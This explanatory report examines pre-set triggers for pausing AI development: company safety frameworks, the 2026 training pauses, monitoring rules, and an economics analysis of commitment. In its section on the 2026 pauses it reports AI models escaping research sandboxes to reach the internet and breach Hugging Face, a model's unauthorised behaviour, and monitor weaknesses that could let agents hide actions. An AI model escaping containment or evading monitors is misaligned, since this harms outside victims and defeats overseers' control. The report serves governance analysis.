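# Automatic consequences for failed AI safety tests: pauses and regulator intervention

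## What an automatic safety trigger is and why anyone would bind themselves with one

An automatic safety trigger is a rule, set in advance, that imposes a specific consequence when an artificial intelligence (AI) developer fails or skips a safety test. The consequence may be a pause in training or release, closer supervision, or an order from a regulator. AI companies have included such rules in their own policies since 2023, and lenders, bank supervisors and nuclear regulators have used similar rules for much longer. Most of these rules are not fully automatic because they leave at least one step to someone's discretion, and that person's choice tends to determine whether the consequence follows.

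### The six parts of a trigger

Suppose a developer announces in January that it will not release any model that could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. In June, its new model fails the test for that ability. The release is a week away, the company has sent out launch invitations, and customers have signed contracts.

The rule in the January announcement applies at a *threshold*, the level of danger the developer has said it will not accept. Here, that level is serious help to a novice. Nobody can directly observe whether a model has reached the threshold, so the developer needs a *test* as a substitute. Suppose the test has 200 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, and a score of 60% or more counts as a failure. The model answers 128 correctly, or 64%, so it fails.

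Once the test is scored, somebody still has to make the *determination*, the formal decision that the model has failed, and a week before launch there will be arguments against making it. For example, an engineer points out that 25 of the questions, all of which the model answered correctly, may well have leaked into its training data. Without them the score is 103 out of 175, or 59%, and the model passes.

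If the determination goes against the model, the *consequence* is a pause in release. The January announcement did not mention internal use, so the company's staff keep working with the model during the pause. The chief executive can grant a *waiver*, a decision not to apply the consequence even though the model has met the condition for it, and in this case no outsider has the right to object. The *exit condition* is what the developer must show before the pause ends. If the company did not specify one in January, the pause lasts until someone decides to end it, whether that is after an afternoon or a year.

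Once the developer had settled the threshold and the marking scheme, the scoring was the only step here that needed no further choice.

OpenAI came fairly close to this situation in 2024. Some members of its safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol for GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. The tests took one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. In September 2026, by contrast, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems put it in Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company was weighing the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour, so the pause looks like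 a judgement people made at the time rather than the result of a rule.

### If-then commitments

Most AI triggers so far are *if-then commitments*, in which a developer promises to take a given protective step if its model reaches a given threshold. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, to develop it. In general, if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

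Karnofsky's main example of a threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is a model that can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, this person has a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and "substantial" might mean a chance above 10%.

Once a model crosses the line, the developer may deploy it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store it where a terrorist would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means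 pausing development when warning signs appear, some distance short of the line, and Karnofsky suggests building in such a buffer.

Automatic triggers are appealing partly because people can agree to the same commitment even if they disagree about when, or whether, AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models within a year expects the protections to take effect soon, while someone who thinks the danger is decades off or imaginary expects to pay for little beyond some testing. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, makes the same point in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. Drawing on experience advising companies, Painter adds that managers tend to see security work as nice to have but unrelated to the product. A commitment shows them that inadequate security could some day delay the next model, and they hire accordingly.

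Deciding whether the "if" condition has been met is harder than the if-then form suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses much the same definition, and notes that in 2025 several developers announced early-warning alerts or could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. A workable commitment therefore has to cover uncertain results as well as a clear yes or no.

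### From "must" to "may"

Triggers differ in how much choice they leave. The strictest would take effect without anyone making a decision, as if software blocked the publication of any model whose test score exceeded a limit. Real examples are scarce. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came close in November 2026 with a 14-day waiting period before it uses newly trained AI to research future models, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes. The wait has a fixed length and applies even if nobody has found the model dangerous. The company could still repeal the rule.

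A "must act unless" rule makes the consequence the default, and anyone who wants to avoid it must invoke an exception. The Carnegie Endowment primer allows for such an "escape clause": a developer may stop keeping its commitments if a competitor that does not share them is close to building more capable models. The exception can carry obligations. In the version Painter describes, a developer that carries on would notify the authorities that the overall risk is now intolerably high, press for state intervention, and tell its employees and the public that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

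A "may act" rule only marks the point at which someone starts to consider acting. The US Federal Reserve, for example, had said that it would keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%. In December 2013, with unemployment at 7%, its chairman Ben Bernanke reminded reporters that such numbers were "thresholds, not triggers". The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013) shows that he meant crossing one would not automatically raise rates, but would only make it appropriate for the committee to consider raising them. The committee already expected to keep rates near zero until well after unemployment fell below 6.5%.

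AI companies use both kinds of wording. OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" at critical thresholds, whereas Elon Musk's company xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", according to the review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The conditions attached to a commitment also matter, because a "must" that depends on the chief executive's judgment leaves a company about as much room as a "may".

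### Why a sincere promise may not survive

A company that means to be careful could respond carefully to each test result as it arrives, so it is fair to ask why it should write the rule down beforehand. Economists had a similar argument about monetary policy. Until 1977, as Fischer (1988) recounts, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a central bank could always choose to do what the rule prescribed.

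*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a policymaker who decides afresh each time ignores how people's expectations of later policy affect what they do now. For example, society would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the government's best course is to build dams and levees. People expect this, so unless a law forbids building, they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams. Patents address the same problem. After an inventor has made a discovery, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if a government were known for doing so, there would soon be fewer inventions.

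The mathematics is short. A policymaker sets policy π₁ now and π₂ later, private people make decisions x₁ now and x₂ later, and S measures how well society does. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions respond to policy. When the second period arrives, x₁ is history, so a policymaker with discretion picks the π₂ that satisfies

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A policymaker who could settle π₂ at the outset would add one more term to the left-hand side, for the effect of the later policy on the earlier decisions:

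∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁]

The two choices are the same only when this extra term is zero, which happens when people do not react in advance or when their reaction does not affect S. Otherwise the best plan is *time inconsistent*, meaning that it was best when the policymaker made it but is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. This problem arises even when everyone agrees on the goal, and Kydland and Prescott stress that it does not come from policymakers being "stupid or evil".

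For the AI developer, x₁ is whatever other people do between the promise in January and the test in June. Customers sign contracts, safety-minded engineers take jobs at the company, and a regulator decides that it can wait. In an example with invented numbers, pausing the release would cost the company $2 billion. Releasing the failed model would cause expected harm of $10 billion, of which the company would bear $0.5 billion in lawsuits and lost business. On the day of the failure, the company compares a $2 billion loss from pausing with a $0.5 billion loss from releasing, and it waives the pause. This leaves the company $1.5 billion better off and other people $9.5 billion worse off, for a net loss of $8 billion.

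To work out whether the company would have promised honestly in January, we also assume that it had a 10% chance of failing the test, that having others believe the promise was worth $400 million to it, and that a pause would prevent the harm entirely.

| Position in January | Gain from others' trust | Expected cost to the company of a failed test | Net for the company | Expected harm to others |
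|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise; releases regardless | $0 | $50m | −$50m | $950m |
| Promise it cannot waive | $400m | $200m | +$200m | $0 |
| Promise it can waive; others believe it | $400m | $50m | +$350m | $950m |
| Promise it can waive; others see through it | $0 | $50m | −$50m | $950m |

A binding promise leaves the company $250 million better off than no promise, so its managers can sincerely make one in January. By June they have already had the $400 million and have only the $2 billion and the $0.5 billion left to compare. The company would profit most from a promise that others believed but it could drop. However, customers and regulators who reason like the house-builders on the flood plain will expect it to do so, and it will then gain nothing from promising. The company therefore has a selfish reason to bind itself, since it profits from a promise only if others believe it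 cannot back out.

The AI example has a second problem that the flood plain example does not. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker wants what is best for society and still goes wrong. The developer bears only a twentieth of the $10 billion harm, and if it bore all of it, it would pause in June without any promise. So a commitment in the AI case has to correct for harm that falls on others as well as for bad timing. For the commitment to hold in this example, the waiver must cost the company more than $1.5 billion. Damage to its reputation might be enough if the company expects to make many more promises. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) casts doubt on this, arguing that companies may sincerely intend to put safety first but cannot credibly promise it without outside enforcement while shareholders press them to cut corners. Loan covenants and emergency orders are two ways to give the decision to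 someone else.

### The case for keeping discretion

Some of the best arguments against rigid triggers come from Karnofsky himself. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which in February 2026 dropped the company's pledge to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Karnofsky (2026) calls any rigid commitment in such a policy a "double-edged sword", because it makes the wrong thing harder to do later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, but makes the right thing harder if they did not.

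Karnofsky gives an example of how poorly a rule can fit what later happens. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter tier of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model posed little risk of helping people to make weapons. More than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Extra safeguards are a tolerable response to that kind of doubt. But if the rule had required a pause in release until the model was proven safe, the company might have spent those nine months paused, in what he calls a "grey zone".

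Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how often alarms are false. Suppose a pause costs $2 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm if the alarm is true, but none if it is false. For society as a whole, pausing is then worthwhile only if more than one in five alarms is true. It is less worthwhile if a rival would release an equally dangerous model a month later, because the pause would prevent only part of the harm. Delays also matter between close competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called even six weeks "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

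A harsh consequence can also bias the judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky writes that under the old policy, Anthropic knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could be extremely damaging to the company, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, though he is not a neutral witness. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the policy change at first but came to accept it because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not follow. They also note two drawbacks. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

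People who favour binding rules can still allow them to change. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and slow to change "in all but emergency situations", for instance through a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect. This only partly suits AI, because two years spans several generations of models, and a company that has failed a test and has a launch date to meet has every reason to call its situation an emergency. AI rules can still follow the same principle if people are free to revise them without hurry between tests, and revision becomes hard once a result is in.

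Karnofsky prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, with embarrassment and poor performance reviews for missing them. He credits the old policy with gains of this sort, chiefly stronger defences against users who try to trick a model into helping with weapons. But in February 2026 he wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or slow development significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training later that year, but Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a choice to meet a higher standard, not a response to a specific incident.

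## What AI companies promise to do at a threshold, and what they did in 2026

Most of the if-then commitments in force today come from the AI companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed (Williams and Freund). *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve would have scored 52%. The frameworks are mostly vague about pauses, and the paper found that nearly all the companies failed to specify how capable a model would have to become before they paused its development.

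OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped training, testing or releasing models several times in 2026. Their frameworks explain only a small part of this.

### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. If the company could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level, it would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the levels implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped its safety procedures. The pause would end once the safeguards were ready, and Anthropic itself would judge whether these conditions had been met.

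The second version, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but gave Anthropic more room to decide when they were needed. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could replicate itself and adapt without human help would automatically have required stronger safeguards. The new version made this ability a "checkpoint" that called for further testing. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them that way. Staff would instead make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The company dropped a sixfold scaling buffer that had served as a safety margin, saying nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. It also allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three.

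Anthropic gives these reasons in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and they are sensible. But an outsider can check fairly easily whether a company ran a named test within three months, and would find it much harder to check whether its staff made a good case.

The company had also found the stricter rules hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one field the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

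Anthropic made two further changes in 2025. In March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers whom ASL-3 security had to stop, and it activated ASL-3 for the first time the same month. It argued that the main weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one made little difference. Even if that is right, the company met the requirements for crossing a threshold partly by changing them shortly beforehand.

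The pledge remained, however. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to deploy or even store a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the stricter safeguards were already in place.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general pledge to pause.

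### The argument over dropping it

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them pauses while the others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore split its old policy into plans that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and more ambitious recommendations for the industry that it says it cannot commit to following alone.

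The company acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and added an exception for that situation, in the way the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests. The two approaches lead to different results when nobody knows how careful the competitors are. Anthropic would then have to pause under a pledge with an exception, because it couldn't show that the exception applied, whereas it may continue under version 3, which requires a delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors.

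One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the change, complains that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment to depend on other companies making equivalent ones, it could have said so. The commenter read the original text as clearly unconditional, and so calls the move to a conditional policy "massive".

This is a serious objection because people rely on such promises when they make decisions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. An engineer who turned down another job in 2024 because of the pause pledge cannot take that job now. Kydland and Prescott's inventors have the same problem when a government abolishes patents after they have made their discoveries. Anthropic might reply, correctly, that it had always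 called the policy a living document, but a promise that its maker can revise at any time should not have persuaded the engineer of much.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay both development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay until it finds one or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

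A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The alternative test is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, meaning a doubling of its rate, that plausibly comes from automating research. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, two years of progress fit into one, and the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

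Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold does not apply if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement.

Many cases fall between the two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with poor safeguards is three months behind, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no secure lead and cannot claim that all its competitors are safe. The same is true if Anthropic cannot find out what the rival is doing. This could easily be the normal situation, since Amodei has said that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy therefore constrains Anthropic least when competition is close and competitors are careless, which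 is also when a pause would hurt the company most.

Lower thresholds require safeguards but no pause. For example, if a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters that block dangerous answers, whatever other companies do. If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match it but need not delay anything.

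The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the company justifies going ahead largely by claiming that other companies' models are already dangerous. This check is useful because pointing to a competitor's carelessness is the easiest way for a company to excuse its own.

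The chief executive and the same officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so there is no waiting period of the kind Kydland and Prescott recommended. By July 2026, the policy had gone through nine versions in under three years, five of them since February. Some changes made it stricter. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

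### OpenAI's framework and its exceptions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two main thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it sets the condition for resuming development.

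In the same edition, OpenAI added a clause letting it "adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. The company promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's, because OpenAI would have to announce publicly that it was using the clause, whereas Anthropic can go ahead if neither of its two situations applies.

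The 2025 edition also narrowed what OpenAI tracks. The company no longer treats mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong liked the clearer structure and the new attention to models that misbehave during internal use. However, the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and the reviewer concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The reviewer was especially worried about the thresholds for cybersecurity, which was the first area where an OpenAI model reached the Critical level.

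*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August 2026, after the events described below, OpenAI promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework again. No third version seems to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI published a separate governance framework in May, but describes it as an account of how its practices fit new legal requirements, with the Preparedness Framework remaining the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore seems to have been working, at least until the end of November 2026, with thresholds it had written by April 2025.

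Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves similar room for choice. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise tests. By 2025 the company had added that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

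### Astra and the Critical threshold

The clearest test of a written threshold came in August 2026. OpenAI's internal evaluations of Astra, a model it was developing, showed large gains in programming and cybersecurity. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

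A model reaches this level if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted before it was sure, pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions whenever it acted as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for their environments to be upgraded, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

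OpenAI formally designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber use, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. OpenAI acknowledged to Axios that these protections also block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies trying to repair their own systems (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

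OpenAI's response was less drastic than the phrase "halt further development" might suggest, and only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. To its credit, OpenAI treated an uncertain result as positive, which gave it most of those days to strengthen its safeguards before the determination. That is roughly the early buffer that Karnofsky recommends. The threshold made OpenAI act but didn't specify how much it had to do. OpenAI chose which work to pause, wrote the security requirements and judged that it had met them.

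OpenAI now sells models it rates Critical, under restrictions. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which supports giving defenders access.

### The pauses of 2026

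Most of the year's other pauses followed something going wrong. In July, OpenAI models in an internal test reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August measures to this incident and the early evidence about Astra. The measures included a halt to much of the company's reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

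On 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training, gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned this on 23 October.

The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic's largest pause came in November and did not follow an incident.

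In every case the company itself decided both to stop and when to start again.

| Pause | What stopped | What prompted it | Exit condition | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | A check of each job | Jobs resumed one by one under tighter limits |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security requirements | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | The work meets the requirements | Jobs resumed as OpenAI upgraded their environments; it released Astra on 3 September |
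| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra | Safer training environments and, for the largest run, more evidence about the model's behaviour | Training resumed after two weeks, and the largest run on 28 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training gained limited internet access | Security tests and repairs | Both resumed on 1 October, with training cut off from the internet |
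| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | The model meets OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI was still holding it back on 18 November |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | No incident; Amodei cited a higher standard of safety | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security | Training is due to begin in January 2027 |

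Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks earlier in the year.

Only the restrictions on Astra clearly followed from a threshold the company had written beforehand. The August halt to reinforcement learning is a mixed case, because OpenAI cited both an incident and a threshold. The July and September pauses were reactions to incidents. OpenAI had not published a figure or test that would have let anyone predict the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

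Anthropic's policy did not require its November delay. The policy requires a delay in two situations, but since April it has also stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The company may yet turn this practice into a rule. In October it promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

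This record fits Karnofsky's view that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy. It also gives some support to people who prefer discretion to automatic consequences. The frameworks mostly list abilities that would make a model dangerous in the wrong hands, whereas the incidents of July and September happened inside the company, before it had released the models involved. Waiting for a model to cross a threshold would have taken too long, and managers stopped without one, even though they lost time and money by doing so.

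But they may have had unusually strong reasons to stop. The Hugging Face incident had an outside victim and drew heavy press attention, so carrying on as before would have embarrassed OpenAI. A failed test that nobody outside the company knows about creates no such pressure. The case for a rule fixed in advance rests mainly on these undisclosed failures, and the pauses of 2026 provide little evidence about how companies would respond to them.

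Anthropic's six-week delay is the best counterexample, since no public scandal forced it. The company used the time to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights, according to Scripps News. It did this within weeks of a stock market debut, when investors might have preferred a faster launch. The blogger thezvi criticizes this kind of leadership in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that a company that races to the front to set a good example also induces everyone else to race.

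### How a pause ends

The exit conditions in the table are loose, and the companies judged for themselves whether they had met them. The September pause is an example. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments, and the agents found previously unknown weaknesses through which they could reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes a blog post in which OpenAI said that almost every service that still had some outside connection had a flaw. The company fixed the weaknesses the agents had found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training.

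This testing was serious and seems to have made the systems safer. OpenAI reported that the agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. But the company had not announced in September how many escape attempts would have to fail, or for how long, before training could restart. Without such a standard, outsiders cannot tell whether safety or the schedule determined the 11 days.

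Outside checks were also incomplete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it relied on in production, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

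One restriction from September remains in force. OpenAI trains its frontier models with a stored collection of web pages instead of a live internet connection, and will do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not explained what those safeguards would be. A vague exit condition does less damage here than in a release pause, because training can continue under the restriction and the company is under less pressure to declare the condition met.

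### Stopping a single job within minutes

The rules that come closest to being automatic are much smaller in scale. Since August, OpenAI has used software that inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and passes anything worrying to automated investigators, which look for signs such as data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

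This is a fairly strict "must act unless" rule. Doubt is enough to require a pause, even without proof that the model did anything wrong. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. After the early August determination, OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

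In November OpenAI went further and began automatically stopping training if its monitors detected that the model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central control can also cut off further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI built this control into the computing system so that research teams don't each have to write their own off switch, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

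It makes sense that companies automate small pauses first. The $2 billion release pause in the earlier example was worthwhile only if more than one alarm in five was true. If stopping a single training job costs $20,000 and could prevent an intrusion that does $10 million of damage, stopping it is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 500 is true. The company can leave that decision to software or a tired engineer, without a board meeting.

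The danger is that such rules don't settle when to stop training a model altogether. If monitors stop the same model 20 times in a week, someone still has to decide whether to continue training it, even if each stop works perfectly. OpenAI has not published a number of alerts at which it would end the whole run.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has also proposed that developers complete a safety case before beginning a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public.

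For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside the company while it is learning. The developer could support this with three narrower claims, which correspond to the three kinds of safeguard OpenAI relies on: the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful; if it does, its environment will contain it; and if it gets out, monitors will detect this and staff will stop it in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as the behaviour of smaller models trained in the same way, or the results of attempts to break out of the environment.

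OpenAI did something like this in August, when it kept its largest run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The September incident shows why the argument has to come so early. The model reached the internet while still in training, so a review just before release would have been too late.

A safety case also changes what happens when a test is missing or inconclusive. Under an ordinary trigger, training continues until someone determines that the model has failed a test, so a skipped test or an inconclusive result doesn't stop it. If the developer needs an accepted safety case before training, a missing test leaves the case incomplete and the run does not start. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who also knows the most about the model.

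The main difficulty is that the model does not exist yet, so the developer has to predict its behaviour from smaller models, and new abilities may appear only in the larger one. The three safeguards also may not be independent. If each had a one in 20 chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together only once in 8,000 runs. But OpenAI's monitors work best when a model writes out its intentions in its reasoning, so a model that has learned to hide a harmful aim could defeat both the first safeguard and the monitors. If it is also good at breaking out of its environment, the true risk could be closer to one in 20.

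Someone therefore has to judge whether the argument is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company admits that the new requirements slow its releases. If a safety case is weak and the computers for a large run are ready, its reviewers will face much the same pressure as engineers grading a test a week before launch.

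## Debt covenants and what happens when borrowers breach them

In every pause of 2026, the company that had to stop also decided whether to stop. Company loans separate these roles. A loan contract normally contains *covenants*, terms that require the borrower to do, avoid or maintain something, and a breach gives the lender new rights.

Covenant breaches are common. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, found that more than a quarter of listed US non-financial companies reported breaching a financial covenant between 1996 and 2005. Many of these companies were in no immediate danger of missing a payment. Even a company with a BB credit rating, just below investment grade, had a 7% chance of a breach within a year.

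### From the test date to default

A financial covenant sets a limit on some figure from the borrower's accounts. The most widely used ones limit debt or interest payments relative to earnings, and lenders typically check them every quarter, according to *Sophisticated Borrowing Constraints and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Ebsim, Lian and colleagues, 2026). Earnings here usually means EBITDA, or profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation.

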